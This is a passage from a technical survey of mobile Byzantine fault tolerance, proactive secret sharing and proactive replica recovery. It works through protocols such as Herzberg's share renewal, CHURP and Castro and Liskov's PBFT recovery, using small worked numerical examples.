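The attacker therefore has to choose which broadcasts to interrupt before it knows which leader will matter. With one mobile crash and two leaders, a view succeeds with probability at least ½, and the expected time to a decision is at most six message delays. These figures assume that the network delivers messages on time, that both leaders are honest at the start of each view, and that taking full control of a node, unlike crashing it, takes one message delay.

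This protocol needs only 3f + 1 replicas, where f counts crashed and Byzantine replicas together. Seven replicas can therefore tolerate one crash that moves between replicas and one Byzantine replica. This many replicas is enough because a crash leaves a replica's memory and keys intact, so the replica can resume work immediately without a cured state. The Byzantine replicas in the model never recover, so the result does not cover an attacker who takes full control of one replica after another.

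### Storing a value takes fewer servers

The number of nodes required also depends on the task. A shared register is a value, stored on a group of servers, that clients can read and write. *Tight Mobile Byzantine Tolerant Atomic Storage* (Bonomi, Del Pozzo and Potop-Butucaru, 2015) shows that a shared register needs f fewer servers than agreement in three of the four models, and 2f fewer in the fourth.

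Because the system is synchronous, a client can wait for every reply that will arrive, and then only needs the correct copies to outnumber the wrong ones. Garay's model has at least n − 2f correct servers and f faulty ones, and the cured ones stay silent, so n must exceed 3f. In the two models where cured servers do not know their state, they can also send wrong values, so n − 2f must exceed 2f, which gives n > 4f. The model of Buhrman and colleagues has n − f correct servers and f faulty ones, so n > 2f is enough. For f = 2, the minimum is seven servers in Garay's model, nine in the two models where cured servers do not know their state, and five in that of Buhrman and colleagues.

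The models of Bonnet and Sasaki thus need the same number of servers here, although they need different numbers for agreement. A client receives only one reply from each server, so the attacker gains nothing by making a cured server send different values to different recipients. The figure of 2f + 1 is also lower than PBFT's 3f + 1, but PBFT's servers have to agree on the order of requests and cannot rely on messages arriving on time. Bonomi and colleagues also assume that clients may crash but never send false messages.

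As with agreement, the servers have to keep repairing each other. In every round they exchange copies, and a cured server adopts the value that enough others report. Without this step, an attacker with f = 2 could corrupt all nine copies in five rounds if no client wrote a new value. Some registers can also recover from an arbitrary starting state, which is a stronger property.

### Acting exactly once

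Writing the correct value into memory twice does no harm, but many other actions cannot be safely repeated. *Reliable Broadcast despite Mobile Byzantine Faults* (Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil, 2023) studies a task in which a source sends a message and every node that stays correct for long enough must deliver it to the application exactly once. The paper proves that this is impossible in synchronous settings where agreement and registers are possible, however many nodes there are.

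Suppose the nodes are cash machines and the message tells each of them to pay out 100 dollars. The attacker takes over one machine, wipes its memory and leaves. The machine may have paid before the attacker arrived, or the message may have come while the attacker was in control. If it pays now, it may be paying twice, and if it does not, it may never pay. The other machines cannot tell whether it was honest or faulty when it last reported a payment, so they cannot help. In Garay's model, a cured node learns when the attacker left but not when it arrived, which is not enough to solve the problem.

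Bonomi and colleagues therefore assume a stronger oracle, which tells a cured node the whole period during which it was faulty. With this oracle, they give a working protocol for sources that may send any number of messages. Each message carries the number of the round in which its broadcast began, and nodes deliver it at a fixed point in a four-round exchange. A cured node can then check whether it was faulty at that point, and so whether it still has to deliver the message.

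If each source may broadcast only one message over the life of the system, even the stronger oracle does not help. A source might send one message while honest and a different one while faulty. Receivers must deliver only the honest message, but the same two messages could have come from a source that was faulty first and honest later. The source can learn from its own oracle which case occurred, but a faulty source can lie about it. Both versions of the task are also impossible with the stronger oracle when message delays have no upper bound, because the attacker can visit each recipient just after the message arrives and delete it.

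### Faults that do not keep to rounds

A real attacker has no reason to wait for the end of a round before moving to another node. *Optimal Storage under Unsynchrononized Mobile Byzantine Faults* (Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2017) studies registers without assuming that faults move only between rounds. In its model, δ is the longest message delay and Δ is the shortest time that a fault stays on a server.

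A read takes at least 2δ, one delay for the request and one for the reply. A fault that has to stay on each server for at least 2δ can occupy at most two servers during a 2δ read, because if it leaves the first just after the read begins, it must remain on the second until the read ends. A fault that can move on after δ can reach a third. Servers that it left recently may also still be recovering. The number of servers needed therefore rises as the stays get shorter. It also depends on whether all faults move together at fixed intervals, and on whether a cured server knows its state. The table gives the minimum number of servers, with the value for f = 2 in brackets.

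| Shortest stay | Moves together, server knows | Moves together, server does not know | Moves independently, server knows | Moves independently, server does not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ ≤ Δ < 2δ | 5f + 1 (11) | 8f + 1 (17) | 6f + 1 (13) | 12f + 1 (25) |
| 2δ ≤ Δ < 3δ | 4f + 1 (9) | 5f + 1 (11) | 4f + 1 (9) | 7f + 1 (15) |

Fewer servers are needed if they know when they have been cured, and the reduction is larger here than in the round-based models. Against fast, independent faults, the minimum falls from 25 servers to 13. The proofs don't cover some unusual kinds of algorithm, such as those in which clients communicate with each other, so the minimum could be lower for those.

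The largest numbers apply only to very fast attackers. If a message takes at most a tenth of a second, both rows of the table describe faults that may move after less than a third of a second. An attacker who needs a month for each break-in, like the one in the payment service example, is far slower than that. But even a slow attacker is dangerous if cured servers do not recover, because corrupt copies then accumulate.

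A known limit on message delays matters more than the attacker's speed. Bonomi and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no register can withstand mobile faults in an asynchronous system, even if the faults all move together. If messages can take arbitrarily long, the attacker can visit every server before the first one recovers. PBFT, by contrast, keeps its data safe without any timing assumption as long as the faulty replicas stay the same.

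### What the attacker cannot change

All the models with cured nodes assume that each node keeps its program in tamper-proof memory, so that it runs the correct code as soon as the attacker leaves. They do not show how to build such memory. Without it, a node would go on running the attacker's program, and the number of faulty nodes would only rise. The models also assume that the attacker cannot forge a node's identity, so a faulty node cannot send messages in the name of another.

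An additional protected component, a trusted counter, can reduce the number of nodes required. In *Mobile Byzantine Agreement in a Trusted World*, Pan and Potop-Butucaru give every node a counter that attaches an unforgeable certificate and a unique number to each message, increasing the number by one each time. If each node accepts only the next number in the sequence, a faulty node can no longer send different values to different nodes without detection. This lowers the best known node count for exact agreement from 4f + 1 to 3f + 1 in Garay's model, and from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1 in the model of Buhrman and colleagues. Pan and Potop-Butucaru prove that no deterministic algorithm can work with fewer nodes, even with the counter.

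The mixed-fault formula gives the same two figures, although it concerns approximate agreement. A faulty node that must send everyone the same value counts as a symmetric fault, not an asymmetric one. In Garay's model, a = 0, s = f and b = f, so n > 3f. Without the silent cured nodes, the bound is n > 2f. For f = 2, the counter reduces the number of nodes required by two in either model. But the counter must remain secure while the attacker controls everything else on the machine, whereas the stored program only has to be intact when the attacker leaves.

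## Renewing secret keys so that old thefts become useless

When the attacker leaves replica D of the payment service, it keeps a copy of everything it read there, even after the operators restart D with the right program and balances. If every replica stores the key the service uses to sign receipts, a single break-in lets the attacker forge receipts from then on, however quickly the operators clean the machine.

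Changing the key would solve the problem, but some secrets have to last for years. A company may have to keep a key because its customers' devices all hold the matching public key. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) gives the examples of medical records, wills and trade secrets, which nobody can replace with new ones. Its method keeps the secret the same but regularly changes the pieces in which servers store it.

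### Splitting the secret

The method builds on Shamir's secret sharing. Let f be the number of servers the attacker may control in one period. A dealer picks a random polynomial of degree f whose value at zero is the secret, and gives server i the polynomial's value at i. Any f + 1 of these shares determine the polynomial, while f shares are compatible with every possible secret. All arithmetic is done modulo a prime.

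With three servers, f = 1 and the prime 11, the polynomial 7 + 3x splits the secret 7 into the shares 10, 2 and 5. Servers 1 and 2 can recover the secret by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, which gives 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, or 7 modulo 11. The first share alone reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through it exists for each of the 11 possible secrets.

A mobile attacker can still collect the shares one at a time. Suppose it copies the share with value 10 from server 1 in January and the share with value 2 from server 2 in February. It then has the secret, although it never controlled more than one server at once.

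### Adding shares of zero

Herzberg and colleagues stop this by dividing time into periods and renewing all the shares at the start of each, using a simplified version of a protocol by Ostrovsky and Yung. Every server picks a random polynomial of degree f whose value at zero is zero and deals shares of it to all the servers. Each server adds the shares it receives to its old share, then erases the old share and everything else it used. In the example, the servers pick 2x, 5x and 8x.

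| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Dealt by server 1 (2x) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Dealt by server 2 (5x) | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Dealt by server 3 (8x) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| New share | 3 | 10 | 6 |

The three lines add up to 15x, or 4x modulo 11. The new polynomial is 7 + 7x, which still has the value 7 at zero. An attacker who combines the old first share, 10, with the new second share, also 10, gets 2 × 10 − 10 = 10 instead of the secret, 7. The change is unpredictable as long as one dealer is honest, because that dealer's random line shifts the total whatever the others choose.

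### Checking the dealers

These steps work only if every server follows them. A corrupt server could deal shares of 1 + 2x, which would turn the secret into 8 and make the key useless. It could also send values that lie on no common line. Herzberg and colleagues therefore use verifiable secret sharing, in which each dealer also publishes a disguised form of its polynomial. For each coefficient c it broadcasts gᶜ modulo a second, larger prime, where g is a fixed public number. A server j that received the value u then checks that

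gᵘ = C₁^j × C₂^(j²) × … × C_f^(j^f)

where C₁ to C_f are the published numbers. The formula has no factor for a constant term, so a polynomial that does not pass through zero fails the check.

With g = 2 and the second prime 23, server 1 publishes 2² = 4 for its line 2x. Server 2 received the value 4 and computes 2⁴ = 16, which matches 4² = 16. If it had received 5, it would have computed 2⁵ = 32, which is 9 modulo 23, and detected the fraud because 9 is not 16. Anyone can recover the coefficient 2 from the published 4 here, but no efficient method is known for doing this with large primes on ordinary computers.

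A server that finds a mismatch broadcasts an accusation, which may be false. The accused dealer responds by revealing the value it sent and the random numbers it used to encrypt that value. Everyone can then compare these with the encrypted message, which was already public, and repeat the check. The honest servers therefore agree on which dealers cheated and leave their contributions out of the sum.

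Recent designs keep this procedure but change the cryptography around it. *Pivot* (2026) applies it to a function that servers with a shared key compute for a client without seeing the client's input. The cryptography is based on maps between elliptic curves. *Pivot*'s refresh polynomials also have no constant term, so a dealer can only deal shares of zero.

### The limit per period

The main theorem of Herzberg and colleagues is that the secret stays hidden and recoverable if the attacker corrupts at most f servers in each period and there are at least 2f + 1 servers. For a secret that must last five years, weekly renewal cuts the time an attacker has to break into f + 1 servers from five years to one week. But if the attacker collects f + 1 shares in a single period, later renewals cannot help, because they don't change the secret.

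A server that the attacker controls during a renewal counts towards the limit in both the old period and the new one. Suppose the attacker stole share 5 from server 3 last week and controls server 1 during the renewal. The attacker sees both server 1's old share, 10, and its new one, 3, and can compute the secret from the two old shares, 10 and 5.

The theorem also depends on erasure. If server 2 keeps its old share in a backup, an attacker who copied server 1's share last week can steal the backup this week and combine the two. Deleting only the old share is not enough, because subtracting the dealt values 4, 10 and 5 from the new share recovers it. In *Pivot*, servers erase the received zero-shares and temporary data along with the old share once the new sharing is active. As with Algorand's single-use keys, no other server can verify the deletion.

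Security also depends on which verifiable sharing scheme is used. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel describe attacks on existing proactive schemes and modify the schemes to resist them. The version above publishes g raised to the power of the secret, which can reveal part of the secret, such as its last binary digit. Herzberg and colleagues note that Pedersen's verifiable sharing scheme avoids this leak.

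Finally, the servers should use the key without assembling it on one machine, where an attacker could steal it. In threshold signing, each server computes a partial signature from its share, and the partial signatures combine into an ordinary signature. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) does this for ML-DSA, a US standard signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and renews the shares by adding shares of zero. Its partial signatures have the form z = y + c·s, where s is the server's share, c is public and y is a random value used once. A server must erase y after signing, since anyone who found it could solve for s.

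### Rebuilding a lost share

An attacker may prefer to destroy the secret rather than steal it. In the example, if it changes one share a month and nobody repairs the damage, only one good share is left after two months, and recovering the secret takes two. Each server therefore keeps a fingerprint of every current share, which is g raised to the power of that share. For the new shares 3, 10 and 6, the fingerprints are 8, 12 and 18 modulo 23. During each update, the servers broadcast their lists of fingerprints and accept the majority version, so a server whose share was changed unnoticed can tell that it needs a new one.

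Suppose server 3 has lost its share. If servers 1 and 2 sent it their shares, 3 and 10, it could compute the missing 6 but also the secret. They therefore first disguise their shares with random lines that are zero at x = 3. Server 1 picks 2(x − 3), server 2 picks x − 3, and each sends the other the value it needs. The sum of the lines, 3(x − 3), adds 5 to the first share and 8 to the second, modulo 11. Server 3 receives 8 and 7, and the line through them is 9 + 10x. At x = 3 this gives 39, which is 6 modulo 11, the lost share. At x = 0 it gives 9, which reveals nothing about the real secret. The full protocol adds the same kind of checks as renewal to guard against servers that send false values.

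### Late messages

The 1995 protocol assumes a common clock and a broadcast channel that delivers every message instantly. It treats a server that sends nothing as faulty. On a real network, an attacker could therefore exclude an honest server's contribution by delaying it.

*Asynchronous Verifiable Secret Sharing and Proactive Cryptosystems* (Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues, 2002) gave a practical way to deal and check shares when there is no limit on how long messages take. To renew the shares, each server splits its own share instead of a zero. In the example, server 1 splits 10 with the line 10 + 5x, and server 2 splits 2 with 2 + 3x. Server 3 receives 3 from server 1 and 0 from server 2. It combines them with the formula that recovers the secret from the first two shares, which gives its new share, 2 × 3 − 0 = 6. Contributions from f + 1 servers are enough, so the group need not wait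 for everyone, but all servers must agree on which contributions to combine. As with PBFT, the group needs 3f + 1 servers.

In *APSS*, Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse present another asynchronous protocol and argue that it survives some denial-of-service attacks that synchronous protocols cannot. Falk, Noble and Rabin write in *Proactive Secret Sharing with Constant Communication* that its communication grows exponentially with the number of servers, which limits it to small groups. Both protocols still need a schedule of periods, and an attacker who delays renewal gains time to steal more shares, as Sousa (2007) points out in *Proactive Resilience*.

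### When the servers themselves change

Over several years, operators replace machines, and on public blockchains participants come and go. It is unsafe for a departing server to pass its share unchanged to its successor. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) gives an example with five old servers and five new ones, where the attacker can corrupt up to f = 2 servers in each group and any three shares reveal the secret. The attacker corrupts old servers A1 and A2, then new servers B2 and B3. B2 holds A2's share, which the attacker already has, but B3 holds A3's share, so the attacker now has three shares and can recover the secret despite corrupting only two servers in each group.

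In his thesis, Schultz developed a protocol for asynchronous networks that lets the whole group change between periods and lets the threshold rise or fall. Schultz, Liskov and Liskov (2010) published it in *MPSS* (mobile proactive secret sharing). "Mobile" refers to the secret, which moves from one group to the next.

During such a handover both groups are active, so an attacker can control up to 2f servers. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) raises the threshold for just that time. The secret is the value at (0, 0) of a polynomial B(x, y), which has degree f in x and 2f in y. In normal operation the servers use the first variable, and f + 1 shares are enough to recover the secret. For the handover they switch to the second variable, so that 2f + 1 shares are needed. They then add a random polynomial that is zero at (0, 0) and switch back. With f = 2, an attacker that controls two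 servers in each group has four shares but needs five.

For large groups, Maram and colleagues measured at least 1,000 times less direct communication between servers with CHURP than with the protocol of Schultz and colleagues. CHURP achieves this partly by using an existing blockchain as a bulletin board, which must publish messages within a known time. If direct messages between servers stall, CHURP continues over the blockchain, but less efficiently. It also uses compact commitments that depend on a trusted setup. If that setup fails, CHURP tolerates the compromise of fewer than a third of the servers in each group instead of fewer than half.

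| Protocol | Group can change | Timing within a period | Servers needed | For f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herzberg and colleagues | No | Synchronous | 2f + 1 | 5 |
| Cachin and colleagues | No | Asynchronous | 3f + 1 | 7 |
| APSS, Zhou and colleagues | No | Asynchronous | 3f + 1 | 7 |
| MPSS, Schultz and colleagues | Yes | Asynchronous | 3f + 1 | 7 |
| CHURP, Maram and colleagues | Yes | Synchronous | 2f + 1 in each group | 5 |

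In *Long Live The Honey Badger*, Yurek, Xiang and colleagues argue that earlier protocols for groups with changing membership handle faults badly, and propose an asynchronous protocol designed to handle them. The blockchain project Oasis, in *0023 keymanager secret sharing*, proposes using CHURP for its key managers because, in its existing design, an attacker who broke into one of them would learn past secrets.

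In all the protocols in the table, every server communicates with every other during a renewal, so a group of 100 sends at least 9,900 messages. Falk and colleagues reduce this to a constant number per server by having each server deal only to a few fixed neighbors. Sending fewer messages allows more frequent renewal, but the version that keeps the secret both confidential and recoverable withstands only on the order of √n corrupt servers per period. Even within that limit, an honest server's neighbors may all be corrupt, so the guarantee holds only for the group as a whole.

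### Proving identity after a key theft

All these exchanges assume that servers can send each other private messages and know who sent them. Normally each server has a private key, and the others look up the matching public key in a directory. Falk and colleagues point out that a mobile attacker breaks this arrangement, because it can use a stolen private key to read the server's messages and impersonate the server long after leaving.

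In the example, suppose the attacker records the encrypted traffic of a renewal and holds the decryption keys of servers 1 and 2, stolen in different weeks. If those keys never changed, it could read the values dealt to both servers and work out all three lines, 2x, 5x and 8x. It would then know that the renewal added 4x, and could turn server 2's old share, 2, into the current one, 10. Combining that share with server 1's current share would give it the secret.

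Herzberg and colleagues therefore have every server choose a new key pair at the start of each update, before anyone deals shares. The server signs its new public key with its old private key, and the others check the signature. An attacker who has kept the old private key can also sign a false replacement. But the restored server announces its own new key too, so the others receive two different keys with valid signatures. That proves a theft, though it does not show which key is genuine. The administrators then reboot the server, which generates another key pair internally, and they install the new public key on all the other servers. They never see the private key, but the scheme depends on them to install the right public key. It would also fail if the attacker could block the honest announcement, but the model's broadcast channel prevents this.

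Other servers can take over part of the administrators' role. *Maintaining Authenticated Communication in the Presence of Break-ins* (Canetti, Halevi and Herzberg, 1998) describes a protocol in which the other parties help a compromised party regain the ability to authenticate itself. For example, the group could hold a signing key in shares and use it to certify a restored server's new public key. The members still need a way to tell the restored server's requests from the attacker's. Falk and colleagues call the 1998 solution cumbersome because each party has to exchange messages with more of the others as the group grows.

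One proposal is to give each server a small signing device, such as a YubiKey or the secure chip in a phone. An attacker who controls the server can make the device sign anything but cannot copy its key. After the server is restored, it uses the device to sign new communication keys. The attacker may have collected signatures in advance, so the other servers should ask it to sign a random number they have just chosen. Castro and Liskov's recovery system likewise replaces the session keys between replicas.

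## Restoring a replica step by step

A recovering replica needs new session keys, the right program, and correct, current data. Castro and Liskov added a procedure to PBFT that provides all three automatically. Because recoveries follow a schedule, nobody knows whether a restarting replica was faulty, so the procedure has to repair a corrupt replica without harming a healthy one.

Castro and Liskov's recovery method relies on three protected components in each machine. A secure coprocessor keeps the replica's private key, signs messages with it, and numbers them with a counter that never goes backwards. Read-only memory holds the other replicas' public keys and a small program called the recovery monitor. A watchdog timer interrupts the machine at regular intervals and hands control to the monitor. They assume that nobody can tamper with these components without physical access to the machine.

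### From the timer to the restart

Suppose the timer fires on replica D of the payment service. If D is the primary, it first sends the others a message to move on to the next primary, so they don't have to wait for a timeout. The monitor then writes D's data and message log to disk and reboots the machine with clean code. To check the code, it computes a digest, or short fingerprint, and compares it with one in read-only memory. If the code on D's disk is corrupt, the monitor can fetch a good copy from the other replicas.

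The reboot removes the attacker's program, but the saved data may still be corrupt and the attacker may still know D's session keys. D therefore discards the keys it shares with clients and sends the other replicas new keys for their messages to D. The coprocessor adds its counter value to the message containing the new keys and signs it, so an attacker cannot pass off an old message as a new one.

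After rebooting, D goes back to work immediately, using the data and log it saved. If D was healthy, wiping its memory would add a fault to the system. If C is faulty and silent, A and B have only two of the three votes needed for a quorum, so keeping D out of the voting would stop the service. It would also stop D's recovery, because one of the later steps is a request that the group has to put in order. D cannot vote while it is rebooting, so the service still pauses during that time if C is silent.

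### Containing a corrupt log

If D was faulty, its log may contain false entries, and D could mislead the other replicas by acting on them. D cannot tell which entries are false, but it can limit which requests they can affect. The replicas number all requests and take a checkpoint, a snapshot of the service's data, after every 128 requests. A checkpoint is stable once 2f + 1 replicas have reported the same digest for it. The log has room for the 256 requests after the last stable checkpoint.

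D asks each of the others for the number of its latest checkpoint and of the latest request it has prepared, meaning that it has seen a quorum support that request's place in the order. D accepts a checkpoint number if at least 2f other replicas report a checkpoint no higher than that, and at least f others report a prepared request at least as high. In this example D is healthy and C is lying:

| Replica | Latest checkpoint | Latest prepared request |
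|---|---|---|
| A | 1,280 | 1,400 |
| B | 1,280 | 1,395 |
| C (faulty) | 99,968 | 100,000 |
| D (its own values) | 1,280 | 1,390 |

C's checkpoint fails the second test because no other replica has prepared a request near 99,968. If C had reported 0 instead, its checkpoint would have failed the first test. A's checkpoint passes both. D adds the log size, 256, to A's checkpoint and gets 1,536. D then deletes any log entry above 1,536 and sends no messages about later requests until it has a correct stable checkpoint at 1,536 or beyond. A healthy replica loses no genuine entries in this step, because none can be above the limit.

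Next, D sends the group a recovery request signed by its coprocessor. The other replicas ignore the request if it is a replay or comes too soon after D's previous one, so an attacker cannot keep them busy with repeated recoveries. Otherwise they order it like any client's request. Each replica issues its own new session keys when it executes the request, so the attacker can no longer use the old ones to forge messages from D.

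Suppose the recovery request becomes number 1,410. The last multiple of 128 before it is 1,408, so the other replicas then accept messages only about requests up to 1,408 + 256 = 1,664. No forged message they have already accepted can concern a later request. D takes the higher of its two limits, 1,664, as its recovery point. It has recovered once it holds a stable checkpoint at that number or beyond, because that checkpoint settles every request that a corrupt or forged message from D could have affected. If clients send too few requests to reach that number, the primary adds empty ones.

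### Checking the data against a tree of digests

In the meantime, D checks its copy of the service's data. Castro and Liskov divide the data into 4-kilobyte pages, each with its own digest. Every 256 pages form a 1-megabyte block, whose digest depends on those of its pages. Every 256 of these blocks form a 256-megabyte block, and a root digest covers all the data. With these digests, D can avoid copying everything from another replica, which would take a long time and might import that replica's errors.

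Suppose the attacker has altered one account balance in a gigabyte of data. D first obtains the correct root digest from f + 1 matching replies, just as a client confirms a result, and then works down the tree. If the digest of a large block differs from its own, D asks for the digests of the 256 smaller blocks inside it, then for those of the 256 pages inside the smaller block that differs, and finally for the altered page. The attacker may also have changed a page and left its old digest in place, so D recomputes the page digests in every block that seems to match. D has to read all its data from its own disk, but only the altered page and some lists of digests are sent over the network.

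A single replica, even a faulty one, can supply the page, because D checks the page against a digest it already trusts. The other replicas can keep working. The digest also covers the page's position, so nobody can substitute a genuine page from another position.

In Castro and Liskov's tests, replicas received missing data at about 5 megabytes a second. If clients changed the data faster than that, a replica might never catch up, and the service would have to stop and wait if another replica failed. Fetching pages from several replicas in parallel should raise the rate to the network's limit of 12 megabytes a second, but the system did not do this.

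### Why replicas reject old messages

PBFT replicas act on certificates, which are sets of matching messages from enough different replicas. Recovery can let a certificate combine false votes from replicas compromised at different times. Suppose the attacker controls D in January and makes it vote for request Y, then loses D, takes C and makes it vote for Y in February. If A has kept the January vote, two of the three votes in its certificate may be false, although the attacker never held two replicas at once. Signing votes with the coprocessor would not prevent this, because the coprocessor also signs false votes while the attacker is in control.

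To make votes expire, each replica regularly issues new keys for the messages it receives, for example once a minute. It then deletes the votes it has received for unfinished certificates and rejects any message that uses an old key. Honest replicas resend any messages that are still needed, using the new keys.

As a result, a replica can no longer use an old message to prove to a third party what another replica sent. The 1999 version of PBFT relied on such proofs when it replaced a primary, so Castro and Liskov redesigned that step so that the group could confirm what each replica had sent. This let them replace most digital signatures with message authentication codes, short tags computed with a key that only the sender and receiver share. A signature took 29.4 milliseconds on their machines. A replicated file server took 12 to 15 times as long to finish the same work when it signed its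 main protocol messages as when it used the tags.

### The window of vulnerability

The system stays correct if no more than f replicas become faulty within any period of length

Tv = 2Tk + Tr

where Tk is the longest time between key changes and Tr is the longest time from the moment a replica becomes faulty until it has recovered. The key changes ensure that the messages in a certificate were all sent within a period of at most 2Tk. A single Tk would be enough, except that replicas sometimes accept messages on the word of f + 1 others while changing the primary. Any replica that sent a false message in that period was faulty at the time, so it must have become faulty no more than Tr before the period began. If at most f replicas became faulty in the whole stretch of 2Tk + Tr, no certificate can contain false messages from more than f of them.

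For example, suppose the keys change every 15 seconds and each replica's timer fires every 3.5 minutes. A replica captured just after one recovery finishes stays faulty until its next recovery finishes 3.5 minutes later. The window is 2 × 0.25 + 3.5 = 4 minutes, so with four replicas, the attacker has to capture a second one within four minutes of the first.

The operators choose Tk and the timer setting. If Tk is too short, replicas keep discarding certificates before completing them, so Castro and Liskov advise a value well above three message delays. Tr is harder to control because an attacker who floods the network can delay a recovery, and later criticism of the design starts from this point. To deal with such delays, Castro and Liskov have the other replicas time each recovery and alert an administrator if one takes too long. The administrator can then shut out client requests and let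 the recovery finish over a private network. This interrupts the service, but an attacker who can block recoveries could also block requests.

### What frequent recovery costs

Castro and Liskov measured the overhead of recovery on four replicas, each with a 600 MHz Pentium III processor and 512 megabytes of memory, connected by a 100-megabit network. The replicas ran a file server. The workload imitated software development by creating directories, copying and reading source files, and compiling them. The smaller version used 100 copies of the source files in a 205-megabyte file system, and the larger one used 500 copies in a 1-gigabyte file system. In both cases, they recovered the replicas as often as they could without any two recoveries overlapping.

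| | 205 MB | 205 MB, fast reboot | 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated reboot | 30 s | 1 s | 30 s |
| Longest recovery | 42.6 s | 13.3 s | 143.7 s |
| Timer period for each replica | 3.5 min | 1 min | 10 min |
| Window of vulnerability | 4 min | 1.5 min | 10.5 min |
| Workload without recoveries | 381.3 s | 381.3 s | 2,202.9 s |
| Workload with recoveries | 443.5 s | 482.4 s | 2,257.8 s |
| Slowdown | 16% | 27% | 2% |

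Recovery slowed the system little because three replicas were always available while the fourth restarted. Even in the fast-reboot case, where a replica began a recovery every 15 seconds, the workload took only about a quarter longer. Rebooting took most of the recovery time with the small file system, but with the large one, checking and fetching data took 107 of the 144 seconds.

Replication itself also slows the system. With recoveries, the replicated system took 34, 45 and 27 percent longer in the three cases than the ordinary, unreplicated Linux file server. The comparison slightly favors the Linux server, because it confirmed changes without first making sure they were safely stored, which the file-sharing standard does not allow.

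The slowdown figures are convincing for healthy replicas, but they are weaker evidence about recovery from a real attack. Castro and Liskov simulated the coprocessor, the read-only memory and the watchdog timer in software, and they simulated reboots by making a replica sleep and then reread its data from disk. If an attacker had overwritten the whole gigabyte, fetching it at 5 megabytes a second would have taken about 200 seconds, longer than any complete recovery they measured. They acknowledge that the window stays small only if the attacker does not corrupt the replicas' data.

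### Recovery that erases memory

Because the monitor saves the log before rebooting, a healthy replica still has a record of its votes after it restarts. A simpler procedure would wipe the machine and keep only its identity and signing key. An honest replica might then vote for request X, restart, and vote for the conflicting request Y because it has no record of the first vote.

Mallick and Chebolu (2026), in *When Can Stateless Recovery Defeat Byzantine Quorum Safety?*, worked out how many such replicas it takes to cause harm. Let b be the number of Byzantine replicas and c the number of honest ones that lost their memory during the run. If a certificate needs q votes out of n, two conflicting certificates can exist only if

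b + c ≥ 2q − n

The proof extends the quorum argument for 3f + 1. Two conflicting certificates share at least 2q − n replicas, each of which voted for both. An honest replica does this only if it lost its record of the first vote, so every shared replica either is Byzantine or has lost that record.

With seven replicas, f = 2 and q = 5, the right-hand side is 3. Two Byzantine replicas are not enough, but two plus one honest replica that forgets its vote can be. Suppose F and G are Byzantine and G is the leader. G proposes X to A, B and E, and Y to C and D. E votes for X and then restarts with an empty memory, and G proposes Y to it.

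| Replicas | Vote for X | Vote for Y |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (honest) | Yes | No |
| C and D (honest) | No | Yes |
| E (honest, loses its memory) | Before the restart | After the restart |
| F and G (Byzantine) | Yes | Yes |

Each request now has five votes. If the certificate for X reaches A first and the one for Y reaches C first, the two honest replicas decide differently, and the service may pay out the same money twice.

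Mallick and Chebolu prove that if only one honest replica forgets, a conflict requires all f Byzantine replicas to vote both ways and every other honest replica to vote in exactly one certificate. In this example, the attack would have failed if either A or C had abstained. A second forgetful replica would make b + c = 4, one more than necessary, so the attack could succeed with one replica absent from both certificates. Three forgetful replicas would meet the bound with no Byzantine replicas, so wiping several machines in the middle of a decision is dangerous even when none of them is compromised.

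Meeting the bound makes a conflict possible but not certain. For instance, if a protocol computes each vote from fixed public data, a replica that has lost its memory will compute the same vote again. In the example, Y would get at most three votes, from E, F and G, if the other honest replicas could vote only for X.

### Recording the vote before sending it

To prevent this, each replica writes its vote to durable storage before releasing the signature, and refuses any later vote that conflicts with the record. If E sent its vote first and crashed before writing it down, other replicas could hold a vote that E has no record of. When E writes first, a crash leaves, at worst, a recorded vote that nobody has received. With this rule, at least one of the f + 1 replicas shared by two certificates is honest and has a record of its vote, so two conflicting certificates cannot form.

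The log that Castro and Liskov's monitor saves gives the same protection during planned restarts. It would not help in a sudden power failure, so they recommend a backup power supply that gives each replica time to write its data to disk. Recording every vote in advance protects against sudden crashes too, but adds a write to storage before each vote.

The 2026 result covers only protocols in which one round of votes produces a decision. PBFT uses several rounds with further checks between them, and Mallick and Chebolu say that such protocols need their own analysis. They also assume a fixed set of replicas, certificates that show who signed, only one running copy of each replica, and Byzantine replicas that stay Byzantine throughout. If an attacker moved during a decision, every replica it had controlled would have to count towards b, and a durable record would not help if the attacker could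 erase it before leaving. Protection in that case depends on expiring messages and a short window of vulnerability.

### Why the other replicas cannot supply the missing vote

A replica that has lost its memory can copy the service's data from its peers, but copying may not safely restore its voting record. Google's Chubby, a service that tolerates crashes but not Byzantine faults, had such a replica copy another's state, wait to see one decision, and then rejoin the voting. *Vive la Différence* (2013) points out that the copied state could be older than the replica's own state before the crash, which could lead replicas to diverge. Chubby's developers confirmed the flaw.

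For data storage, a replica can avoid the problem by not answering reads until it has received a new write. *TEE is not a Healer* (2025) uses this approach for processes that lose their memory, which mark themselves as "amnesic" until the write arrives. This avoids the need for durable storage on every machine, but leaves fewer processes able to answer reads in the meantime.

Saving the vote locally is not always enough either, because an attacker who controls the machine's disk can replace the latest record with an older one. *Chimera* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies this rollback attack in systems that run inside trusted execution environments, which are areas of a processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. The hardware can detect a forged record but not a genuine one that is out of date. A replica that accepts an old record may vote twice, as if it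 had lost its memory.

A trusted counter can reveal the substitution. The replica increases the counter with every update and stores the new value with the record, so an older record no longer matches. But a counter in a hardware security chip takes about 97 milliseconds to update, which allows only about ten updates a second. A crash between increasing the counter and storing the record also causes problems. If the replica increased the counter first, its latest record looks outdated and it cannot recover. If it stored the record first, an attacker can still supply the previous record without being detected.

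Liu and colleagues reduce the overhead by handling votes and client requests differently. In their protocols, replicas vote only to elect a new leader, which happens rarely. Each replica stores these votes locally and protects them with a trusted counter. It rebuilds the much larger log of client requests from the other replicas, which already hold copies.

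## How often to restore, and how many spare replicas that takes

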